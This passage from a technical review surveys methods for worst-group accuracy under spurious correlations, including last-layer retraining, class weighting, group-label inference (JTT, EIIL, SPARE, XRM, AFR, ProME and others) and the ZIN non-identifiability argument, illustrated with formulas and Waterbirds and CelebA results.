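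To test this explanation, they removed the minority groups from the data used for ERM, then refitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the training set that included them. WGA rose from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments, but hardly changed on Waterbirds. So a few minority examples can help more in refitting the last layer than in training the features.

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, developed a similar method at the same time. Their method, CROIS, divides the data according to where group labels are available:

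| Group labels available | Data for ERM | Data for refitting the last layer | Data for model selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set only | whole training set | half of the validation set | other half of the validation set |
| Training and validation sets | a share $1-p$ of the training set | the remaining share $p$ | whole validation set |

The method selects the ERM network by its average accuracy, which requires no group labels. It then refits the last layer with group DRO instead of logistic regression on a balanced subset, so it can keep every labelled example.

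With $p = 0.3$ on Waterbirds, WGA was 89.6%, even though the refitting set has only about 17 waterbirds on land. It was 75.2% when Nguyen and colleagues refitted on the same data that had trained the network. The corresponding figures were 90.6% and 69.2% on CelebA and 77.9% and 67.9% on MultiNLI, but the gap was much smaller on CivilComments, at 68.6% and 67.6%. Limiting group DRO to one layer also reduces overfitting. On the same 30% of the Waterbirds training set, group DRO reached 90.2% when it changed only the last layer and 79.8% when it changed the whole network.

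The two papers disagree on how to balance the refitting data. Kirichenko and colleagues found subsampling far better than resampling, with a WGA of 88.3% against 67.7% on CelebA. Nguyen and colleagues found subsampling worse than group DRO on all four datasets, by 14 points on MultiNLI and 9 on Waterbirds. Sample size may explain part of the gap on Waterbirds, because subsampling from 30% of the training set leaves about 68 images, compared with 532 in DFR.

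### How much weight a rare class needs

Weighting also keeps all the data. The usual weight for a rare class is the ratio of the two class frequencies, which makes both classes count equally in the loss. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) shows that this exact balance is not optimal when the last layer has many parameters relative to the data.

In their model, the features of each class follow a normal distribution around that class's mean. The rare class makes up a share $\pi_+$ of the $n$ refitting examples, and the common class makes up $\pi_-$. The layer has $d$ features, and $\delta = d/n$ is less than one. Refitting minimizes squared loss, with weight $\rho$ on the rare class and 1 on the common class.

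With unlimited data, the two classes pull equally on the decision boundary when $\pi_+ \rho = \pi_-$, which gives the usual weight. With limited data, the layer partly fits the noise in individual examples. This shrinks their training errors, and with them their pull on the boundary. The effect is stronger for examples with a larger weight, so the rare class loses more of its pull. In the equations of Stromberg and colleagues, the balance becomes

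$$\frac{\pi_+ \rho}{1 + t} = \frac{\pi_-}{1 + t/\rho}, \qquad t = \frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

where $t$ measures how closely the layer can fit individual examples. Solving for $\rho$ gives the optimal weight:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right) t$$

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and $\delta = 0.2$, the usual weight is 4. In this case $t = 1$, so the optimal weight is $4 + 3 = 7$. The formula holds only if $\delta < 2\pi_+$, that is, when there are fewer than twice as many features as rare examples. Above that limit, no weight can equalize the two error rates. The proof of optimality also assumes that raising a class's weight never raises that class's error.

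In this example, keeping the data matters much more than the exact weight. When each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint, as in Stromberg and colleagues' simulation, their equations give a worst-class error of 5.51% with the optimal weight of 7 and 5.65% with the usual weight of 4. This difference is small, although they say the optimal weight strongly outperforms the usual one. Subsampling gives 9.1%, hardly better than the 9.4% without any correction, because discarding data raises $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.5.

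Real features also vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions. On a CelebA task where 21% of the people have straight hair, three directions captured 99% of the variance, so Stromberg and colleagues set $d = 3$. With 20 refitting examples, the optimal weight is then about 5.3, compared with the usual 3.8, and using the larger weight substantially reduced worst-class error. With 1,000 examples, the two weights are almost identical. The correction is probably too small to matter for a held-out set of several hundred images.

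The formula weights classes, although the same framework could cover groups. If the classes are already equal in size, the correction is zero, so the result doesn't imply that DFR should make its balanced subsets unequal.

### Where ERM's features fall short

Refitting the last layer can change how a network uses its features, but it can't add missing ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case with images of a digit above a car or a truck. The vehicle defined the class, but the digit predicted it perfectly in training and was much easier to learn. After refitting, the network classified the vehicles about as well as one trained on the digits alone, so it had apparently learned little about vehicles from ERM.

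Texture is a more realistic example. When shape and texture conflict, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet follows the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised that share to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. As Kirichenko and colleagues note, later work by Lee and colleagues found that different kinds of shift require retraining different layers.

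Features can also be poor because the training set is small or unlike the pretraining data. Without pretraining, DFR's WGA on Waterbirds was only 53.9%. Izmailov and colleagues tested DFR on satellite images from different world regions, which the network must classify into 62 types of building and land use. DFR raised accuracy in the worst region from 31% to 42%, and a stronger pretrained network raised it to 50.6%. Across 78 networks on Waterbirds, WGA after refitting rose almost in proportion to average accuracy before refitting, so a better network may help more than a different way of refitting.

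### Predicting the missing group labels

Other validation-group methods use the held-out labels to infer the spurious attribute of every training example. They can then train the whole network, using the minority examples in the training set as well. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate network to infer the attribute. The method, SSA, learns from a labelled set $L$ and an unlabelled set $U$.

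Let $\hat{p}(a \mid x)$ be the predicted probability that input $x$ has attribute $a$, and let $\hat{a}(x)$ be the most probable attribute. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{i \in L} -\log \hat{p}(a_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{j \in U} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{p}(\hat{a}(x_j) \mid x_j) \ge \tau_{g_j}\right] \left(-\log \hat{p}(\hat{a}(x_j) \mid x_j)\right)$$

The first term is the usual loss on labelled examples. The second uses the network's own predictions as labels (pseudo-labels), but only where its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau_{g_j}$. This threshold depends on the predicted group $g_j = (y_j, \hat{a}(x_j))$, which combines the known class with the predicted attribute.

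A single threshold would let the large groups dominate. In one CelebA run with few labels, it admitted 45,897 non-blond women but only 712 blond men. SSA fixes the threshold for the smallest group and sets the others so that no group contributes more examples than the smallest one does. Each group then supplied between 501 and 716 examples, including the labelled ones. The predictor's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 75.7% on blond men but fell from 92.2% to 83.3% on non-blond women.

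SSA predicts attributes only for images that the predictor did not train on. In the CelebA run, the predictor trained on about two-thirds of the training images, so labelling the whole set requires at least three runs. SSA then assigns every image its most probable attribute, however uncertain the prediction, and group DRO trains a new network on the resulting groups.

With true group labels only on the validation set, SSA reached a WGA of 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA, 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. Group DRO with true group labels on every training example reached 89.2%, 88.5%, 76.6% and 69.1% in the same experiments, so imperfect group labels can be good enough for group DRO. Compared with the published results for DFR, SSA is slightly better on CelebA and MultiNLI and four points worse on Waterbirds, but it requires training several networks instead of one.

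### Group probabilities instead of hard labels

SSA's final step treats an attribute with a predicted probability of 51% the same as one with 99%. PG-DRO, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023), keeps the probabilities instead. It also suits inherently ambiguous images, such as a Waterbirds image whose background has both land and water.

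In its basic form, PG-DRO trains the attribute predictor on the labelled examples alone. Each training example then belongs to group $g = (y, a)$ with probability $Q_{ig} = \hat{p}(a \mid x_i)$ if $y$ is its class, and zero otherwise. PG-DRO minimizes

$$\max_g \left( \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g} \sum_i Q_{ig} \, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}} \right), \qquad \tilde{n}_g = \sum_i Q_{ig}$$

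PG-DRO uses group DRO with the size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues, but lets an example count partly towards several groups. If an image of a landbird has a loss of 2 and the predictor gives a 60% probability that the background is water, a hard label would add the full loss to the total for landbirds on water, while PG-DRO adds 1.2 to that total and 0.8 to the total for landbirds on land.

Ghosal and Li compared hard labels and probabilities from the same kinds of predictor, using all the validation labels:

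| Predictor | Waterbirds, hard labels | Waterbirds, probabilities | CelebA, hard labels | CelebA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled examples only | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Trained with pseudo-labels, as in SSA | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |

Probabilities improved WGA in three of the four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. With them, the simpler predictor did as well as the one trained with pseudo-labels, so SSA's more elaborate predictor training may be unnecessary when a full validation set is available.

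## Inferring groups when none are labelled

SSA and PG-DRO use a small labelled set to learn to predict the spurious attribute. Group-inference methods have no such labels, so they usually infer groups from how a first network, the reference model, behaves when trained on the class labels. The second stage often applies group DRO or group balancing to the inferred groups.

Inferring groups requires an assumption, because nothing in data without group labels marks a feature as spurious rather than core. Usually the assumption is that a network learns the spurious attribute earlier than the core feature or relies on it more heavily. The methods measure different parts of the network's behaviour, so their inferences can be wrong in different ways.

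### Errors of a partly trained model

The simplest signal is a wrong prediction. JTT, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Just Train Twice*, has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for only $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies in an error set $E$.
3. Train a second network on a dataset that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.

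The second network therefore minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

JTT works if, after $T$ epochs, the first network classifies the majority groups correctly but not the minority groups. If $T$ is too large, the network fits the whole training set and $E$ is empty, while if $T$ is too small, $E$ also contains many majority-group examples. The second key hyperparameter, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, is the weight given to examples in $E$ when training the final network, and a value of 1 gives ERM. Because Liu and colleagues tune both on the final network's WGA, each new value of $T$ requires training two networks.

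Suppose the first network relies only on the background in Waterbirds, so that $E$ contains exactly the 240 exceptions. With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 50$, one epoch has $4{,}555 + 240 \times 50 = 16{,}555$ images, about 3.5 times the size of the training set. The exceptions make up 72% of these images, but the groups are still unbalanced because the same factor applies to every error. Landbirds on water account for 56% of the epoch and waterbirds on water for 6%. The longer epochs also slow training. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured 567 minutes for JTT on Waterbirds with $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 50$, compared with 20 minutes for DFR.

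Two related methods update the example weights throughout training. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest losses, and reselects those examples in every batch. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks together. The first has a modified loss that emphasises examples it already classifies well, which strengthens its reliance on easy features. The second weights each example by the first network's share of their combined loss. If the first network gives the correct class a probability of 10% and the second gives it 50%, the weight is 0.77. If the first network's probability is 90% instead, the weight is 0.13. Liu and colleagues found that JTT had a higher WGA than either method, and they suspect that alternating updates make training unstable.

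### A partition that violates an invariance condition

An error set records only whether a prediction is right or wrong. EIIL, short for environment inference for invariant learning, also uses the model's confidence. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from a condition that a robust model should meet. If $\Phi(x)$ is the model's output and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two subsets of the data, called environments, then for every output $h$

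$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2]$$

In other words, the same output should imply the same class probabilities in both environments. A model that relies on the background fails this test if most birds on water are waterbirds in one environment but not in the other. EIIL keeps the model fixed and searches for the two environments that violate the condition most:

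1. Train a reference model $\tilde{\Phi}$ with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities to maximize the objective below.
3. Train a new model on the inferred environments, either with group DRO or with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes violations of the condition.

The objective in step 2 is

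$$\max_q \left\lVert \nabla_w \tilde{R}^e(w, q) \big|_{w=1} \right\rVert, \qquad \tilde{R}^e(w, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell(w\,\tilde{\Phi}(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $w$ is a number that scales the model's output. The gradient is zero when making the model more or less confident would not reduce its loss in that environment.

A simplified Waterbirds example shows why this can reveal the groups. Suppose the reference model relies only on the background and assigns 95% probability to the class the background suggests, matching the 95% of training images that follow the correlation. With logistic loss, each image that follows the correlation contributes −0.147 to the gradient before averaging, and each exception contributes +2.797. In a random split, these contributions roughly cancel within each environment, because $0.95 \times (-0.147) + 0.05 \times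 2.797 \approx 0$. If one environment contains all the exceptions and the other contains everything else, the two gradients are +0.14 and −0.14. Any other split mixes positive and negative contributions, which brings both gradients closer to zero.

Creager and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that most violates the condition separates the examples where that feature agrees with the class from those where it conflicts. This is not guaranteed when the reference model also uses the core feature.

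Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) tested this assumption on digits whose colour agrees with the class in about 85% of training examples. Randomly changing a share of the class labels controlled how well the digit's shape predicted the class. With more than 20% of the labels changed, ERM relied on colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM trained on the dataset's own environments. With less than 10% changed, ERM relied mostly on shape and did well, while EIIL failed, so EIIL can do harm when ordinary training already works. With a reference model that used only colour in place of the ERM model, EIIL did well at every level of label noise.

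On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a reference model that was not fully trained, so stopping time matters here too. On the much larger CivilComments dataset, Creager and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a faster rule, which in this case separated the model's errors from its correct predictions. EIIL then finds the same kind of split as JTT and differs only in the second stage.

### Clusters of early outputs

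An example from a minority group need not be an error. SPARE ("separate early and resample") therefore compares the network's outputs within each class. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, derived the method from an analysis of a two-layer network. In the first steps of training, such a network is almost linear, and its output is roughly the sum of a core and a spurious contribution. These grow in proportion to

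$$\text{core: } \lVert v_c \rVert^2 \, \frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{spurious: } \lVert v_s \rVert^2 \, \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}$$

where $\lVert v_c \rVert$ and $\lVert v_s \rVert$ are the strengths of the two features, $n_c$ is the size of class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ count the examples with attribute $s$ in class $c$ and in the other class. If both features have a strength of 1, the Waterbirds group sizes give these contributions towards the correct class:

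| Group | Core | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.49 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.77 | −0.18 | 0.59 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.23 | −0.72 | −0.49 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

In this idealised case, the network already classifies landbirds on water correctly, so an error set would miss the entire group. But within each class, the outputs for the two backgrounds are 0.90 apart, which a clustering algorithm can detect. SPARE uses this gap as follows:

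1. Train the network with ERM for a few epochs, usually one or two if it is pretrained.
2. Cluster the examples in each class by the network's output. Silhouette analysis, which compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one, determines the number of clusters.
3. Give each example a weight $w_i$ equal to one divided by the size of its cluster, and sample training batches with probabilities proportional to $w_i^\lambda$.

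With $\lambda = 1$, every cluster appears equally often. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ from the silhouette scores instead of tuning it. Unlike JTT's repetition, this resampling does not lengthen the epochs. Because a class can have more than two clusters, SPARE can also separate several minority groups, which is useful when a dataset has more than one spurious attribute.

The clusters match the groups only if each class has a majority group much larger than its minority groups and the spurious feature's effect exceeds the noise. The groups remain separable after the nearly linear phase if the spurious feature has less noise relative to its strength than the core feature.

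On the standard benchmarks, Yang and colleagues use validation group labels to choose the epoch at which SPARE forms its clusters. They also tried SPARE without these labels on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. They inspected the clusters from four early epochs and found that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as a result. Training on SPARE's clusters raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. These percentages are consistent with a test group of only 26 images, which would make the gain three images. The experiment still required human judgement, because the researchers inspected the clusters by eye instead of using group labels.

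### Comparison with a second dataset

The methods so far infer the spurious feature from how a network learns. A more direct approach uses the definition of a spurious correlation as one that can change between datasets. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier to produce an attribute guess $\hat{a}$ for each example. Their method, GIC (group inference via data comparison), uses frozen features from a trained network and a second dataset with a different mix of groups. It minimizes

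$$H(y, \hat{a}) - \gamma \, \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat{a}) \,\|\, P_{\text{comparison}}(y \mid \hat{a})\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the class and the guess, so it favours guesses that predict the class well in the training data. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ, so it favours guesses whose relationship to the class changes between the datasets. $\gamma$ controls the influence of the second term.

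In Waterbirds, 85% of the training images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with 22% in the validation set. A guess based on the background therefore has a large KL divergence, while a guess based on the bird has none because the bird determines the class in both datasets. After training the classifier, GIC combines each guess with the known class to form groups for a second-stage method.

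The comparison data can come from a validation set or from unlabelled test data. If the class labels are missing, Han and Zou compare the distributions of the features instead. If neither dataset is available, they construct a comparison set by sampling the training data unevenly, for instance by oversampling an ERM model's errors. GIC then again relies on those errors to identify minority examples.

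GIC assumes that the correlation between the spurious attribute and the class differs between the two datasets, while the relationship between the core feature and the class stays the same. If both datasets have the same mix of groups, the second term has no effect and GIC becomes ordinary ERM-based inference. Han and Zou acknowledge that the distributions are similar in CelebA, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training set and 0.92% of the validation set, so by their own argument the second term should contribute little there. Surprisingly, WGA with the same second-stage method was still 89.4% for GIC, compared with 80.6% for ERM-based guesses.

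That second-stage method is a form of Mixup that blends pairs of images with the same class but different attributes, or the same attribute but different classes. It suits GIC because most of GIC's wrong guesses on CelebA labelled short-haired women as men. Such mistakes put majority examples into the inferred minority group, which harms resampling, but blending in a short-haired woman can still weaken the link between blond hair and a typically female appearance. With group DRO instead of Mixup, GIC's WGA fell from 89.4% to 82.1% on CelebA and from 86.3% to 80.2% on Waterbirds. Han and Zou list GIC in their results table among the methods that need no group labels, but they used validation group labels to choose the number of training epochs.

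### Mistakes that two networks share

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, show how much the stopping point can matter on Waterbirds, where earlier group inference gave a WGA of 79% with exactly the right stopping point and 68% without early stopping. Their own method, XRM (cross-risk minimization), uses two networks, or twins, and a tuning rule that requires no group labels:

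1. Split the training data randomly into two halves and assign one to each twin.
2. Train each twin on its own half, and let it predict the classes of the other half.
3. During training, replace an example's label with the class predicted by the twin that did not train on it, with a probability that depends on that twin's confidence.
4. Repeat with different hyperparameters, and keep the pair of twins that ends with the most changed labels.
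5. Put every example that at least one twin misclassifies, judged by its original label, into one environment and all other examples into the other.

With $C$ classes and a predicted probability $p$, the probability of replacing the label in step 3 is

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

For two classes, this is 90% when the twin is 95% confident, 20% when it is 60% confident and zero when it is 50% confident. If the predicted class is already the label, the label stays the same.

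Step 3 is meant to make the twins worse at classifying minority examples. Two ERM networks would classify about half of these examples correctly, which would spread them over both environments. XRM replaces the labels of waterbirds on land with "landbird", which makes the next predictions depend even more on the background. Pezeshki and colleagues describe this as an echo chamber. Step 5 also works for the validation set, so the final model's hyperparameters can be chosen by its worst accuracy on the inferred groups.

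The table shows the WGA of group DRO on the true test groups when it trains and tunes on three kinds of labels:

| Dataset | Classes only | Human group labels | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| ColorMNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |

These results are strong evidence that group inference can work in the fully unlabelled setting. On six of the seven datasets that Pezeshki and colleagues tested, XRM averages 79.5% and human labels average 80.1%. Including the seventh, a dataset of coloured digits called ColorMNIST, puts XRM's average eight points ahead. XRM's performance also depends on the second stage. When subsampling replaced group DRO, XRM was nine points behind human labels on Waterbirds and 26 points behind on CivilComments.

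XRM assumes that confident mistakes on held-out examples come from the spurious correlation. Wrong class labels can cause these mistakes too, and Pezeshki and colleagues note that a method for handling noisy labels uses a similar signal. On a badly labelled dataset, XRM could therefore put mislabelled examples and true minority examples in the same environment. Choosing the twins with the most changed labels would not correct this.

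### Inferring groups while refitting the last layer

Some methods never assign examples to explicit groups. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, is a version of last-layer retraining that replaces DFR's group-balanced data with weights from the ERM model. Its steps are:

1. Train a network with ERM to convergence on 80% of the training set.
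2. For each example in the remaining 20%, record the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the network gives to the correct class.
3. Compute a weight for each of these examples and refit the last layer on them, with a penalty for moving far from the original layer.

The weights are

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma \hat{p}_i)}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j} \exp(-\gamma \hat{p}_j)}$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of refitting examples in class $y$, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples.

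Consider 20 landbirds, of which 19 are on land and have $\hat{p} = 0.95$. The table shows how much of this class's total weight goes to the remaining landbird, which is on water, for two values of its $\hat{p}$:

| $\gamma$ | Exception with $\hat{p} = 0.10$ | Exception with $\hat{p} = 0.60$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% |
| 4.4 | 69% | 20% |
| 8 | 98% | 46% |

A value of $\gamma$ that nearly balances the two backgrounds in one case can put almost all the weight on the exception in the other. Qiu and colleagues found that with $\gamma = 4.4$ on Waterbirds, each of the four groups received between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the training data range from 1% to 73%. Qiu and colleagues still tuned the hyperparameters on validation data with group labels.

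AFR assumes that a fully trained network gives held-out minority examples a lower probability of the correct class than held-out majority examples. This is easier to satisfy than JTT's assumption, because the network may fit its entire training set and no one has to find the right time to stop training. Like DFR, AFR needs a network that has learned the core features. Refitting often takes less than a minute once the features have been computed. In the published results collected in *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AFR's WGA was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 68.7% on CivilComments. These results are within three points of DFR's on Waterbirds and CivilComments but six points lower on CelebA.

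LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar select examples instead of weighting them. Their method, SELF (selective last-layer finetuning), runs a fully trained network and a copy saved early in training on held-out data. It picks the examples on which the two networks' predictions differ most and finetunes the last layer of the fully trained network on them. Measuring disagreement requires no class labels, so only the selected examples need them. LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF nearly matches DFR while using less than 3% of the held-out class labels.

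SELF assumes that the two networks disagree mainly on minority examples, because the early one relies on the spurious attribute and the later one has also learned the core feature. If both networks mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird, they agree, so SELF is unlikely to select the image, whereas AFR would give it a large weight.

### Fragile predictions after convergence

A fully trained network may classify all its training examples correctly, which leaves none of the errors that JTT needs. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, argues that the groups still differ in how often a small change to the input alters the network's predictions. These changes should be more common for minority examples, because the network has to memorize them one by one, while a shared rule covers the majority examples.

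The test compares the network's prediction for each training image with its prediction for a blurred copy. Images whose predicted class changes form one inferred group within their class, and the rest form another. Kumar then retrains the network with resampling, so that all four inferred groups appear equally often. The table shows the share of each true group that changed class under blurring, and what the resulting resampling does to the training data:

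| Group | Prediction changed | Share of training set | Approximate share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 73% | 41% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 4% | 9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 1% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 22% | 37% |

The test detects 70% of the minority examples, but only 37% of the images it selects belong to a minority group. Resampling therefore raises the minority groups' combined share from 5% to about 22%, compared with 50% when resampling uses true group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% with ERM to 80.8%, and true labels gave 85.8% under the same protocol. However, the ERM baseline is low, because ERM has reached 80.1% elsewhere.

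The explanation is also uncertain. The blur removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour, so it affects the bird more than the background. For a waterbird on land, the network may have used the bird correctly and then relied on the background once the bird was blurred. The test would then depend less on memorization than on the core feature having finer detail than the spurious one. If the spurious feature were a small object, such as a metal token in an X-ray, blurring could instead change the predictions for majority examples. Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed and did not vary the amount of blur, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

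### A tree of easy and hard examples

Neural classification trees, the method of Garg and colleagues, return to errors as the signal but build the inferred groups into the final network. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Train a network with one output per class for one to three epochs.
2. Split each class into an "easy" branch for correctly classified examples and a "hard" branch for misclassified ones.
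3. Train the network to predict the branch as well as the class, using a small nonlinear layer for each hard branch and a linear one for each easy branch.
4. Split the branches again in the same way if a further round helps.

For a new image, the network predicts the class of the branch with the highest output. That branch also shows whether the image resembles the easy or the hard training examples.

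Garg and colleagues choose hyperparameters and the number of rounds without group labels. They divide the validation examples by the branch the network predicts and use the lowest accuracy of any set as a substitute for WGA. During training, the rank correlation between this score and true WGA was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA, but only 0.43 on a digit dataset where ERM already had a WGA of 93.9%.

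The trees reached a WGA of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without group labels for training or tuning. On Waterbirds, the hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, they contained 73% of the blond men but only 29% of the non-blond women. Non-blond women are the largest group, so ERM has many examples to learn from.

The method assumes that the first round's predictions almost always follow the spurious attribute. Garg and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, minority examples make up a disproportionate share of the errors. On Waterbirds, the network's WGA after the first round was only 18.6%, which is consistent with this assumption. The short first round has the same purpose as JTT's early stopping. The length of this round differs between datasets and is not among the settings that Garg and colleagues list for their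 automatic search, so the method still depends on a stopping time even though it doesn't need group labels.

### Prototype margins

ProME, short for prototype-margin environments, splits the data by how strongly an example resembles its own class. Wang and colleagues compute a prototype $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, which is the average feature vector of its training examples, scaled to length one. In a task with two classes, the margin of an example with features $\phi(x)$ and class $y$ is

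$$s(x, y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{1-y})$$

ProME trains a network with ERM for a few epochs, then puts examples with margins below the median in one environment and the rest in another. It continues training the same network with penalties for differences between the two environments, saving several versions. It then refits the last layer of each version on group-balanced validation data, as in DFR, and keeps the version with the highest validation WGA. The inference stage uses no group labels, but the last-layer refit does, so the complete method belongs to the validation-group family.

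Margins identify the exceptions if the features contain a clear spurious direction after the first epochs and the noise is smaller than the gap this direction creates. Even then, a median split is crude. The low-margin half of the Waterbirds training set has about 2,400 images, so even if it contained all 240 exceptions, they would make up only 10% of it. Wang and colleagues report that exceptions make up 68% of the low-margin environment on Waterbirds. This figure cannot describe the training set, but it is plausible for the test set, where half of all images are exceptions.

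ProME's WGA was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Controlled experiments on Waterbirds suggest that the inferred environments contribute little to the final result there:

| Version of the first stage | WGA before refitting | WGA after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype margins | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Loss instead of margins | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Margins, no penalties between environments | 73.0% | 90.7% |
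| Margins from a separate, frozen model | 69.0% | 90.6% |

Refitting reduces the spread between first stages from 12.2 points to 1.3, and splitting by the ordinary loss works at least as well as splitting by margins. DFR alone has a published result of 92.9% on Waterbirds, so most of ProME's accuracy there probably comes from the group-labelled refitting data. ProME's larger advantage on CivilComments (78.7% against DFR's 70.1%) is harder to attribute because the two results come from different training protocols. With a shortened training schedule on that dataset, refitting again brought the first stages to within 0.34 points of one another.

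## What theory says can be recovered without group labels

Group-inference methods depend on assumptions about the reference model, usually that it relies on the spurious attribute. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that every method needs some such assumption. They consider data pooled from several environments, where the core feature has the same relationship to the class in every environment but the spurious feature's relationship changes. Without environment labels, the inputs and classes do not determine which feature is core and which is spurious, however many examples there are.

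### Two processes that produce the same data

Their example has a class $Y$ and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to 0 or 1. Half the data come from each of two environments. Two different processes could have generated them:

- In process A, $X_1$ is the core feature and matches the class 75% of the time in both environments. $X_2$ matches it 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second.
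- In process B, $X_2$ is the core feature and matches the class 85% of the time in both environments. $X_1$ matches it 80% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second.

Within an environment, whether one feature matches the class is independent of whether the other does, so the joint probabilities are products. For example, both features match in the first environment of process A with probability $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. The full set is:

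| Features that match the class | A, first | A, second | B, first | B, second | Pooled, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Only $X_1$ | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only $X_2$ | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

Averaging the two environments gives the same four probabilities for both processes, shown in the last column. Someone who knows which environment each example came from can tell which feature has a stable relationship to the class, but the pooled data alone fit both processes equally well.

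The general proof also swaps the roles of the two features. For a core feature $X_v$ and a spurious feature $X_s$, the rules of probability give

$$P(X_v)\,P(Y \mid X_v)\,P(X_s \mid Y, X_v) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

The left side describes a process that generates the class from $X_v$, and the right side describes one that generates it from $X_s$. Both produce the same data, so an algorithm that picks the right feature in one case picks the wrong one in the other.

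### The same experiment with coloured digits

Lin and colleagues compared methods on an image dataset for each process, with the shape of a handwritten digit as $X_1$ and its colour as $X_2$. CMNIST, an existing dataset on which Creager and colleagues had tested EIIL, follows process A, so shape is the core feature. Lin and colleagues built a variant of it, MCOLOR, that follows process B, so colour is the core feature. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the class only 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy:

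| Method | Knows the environments | CMNIST (shape is core) | MCOLOR (colour is core) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

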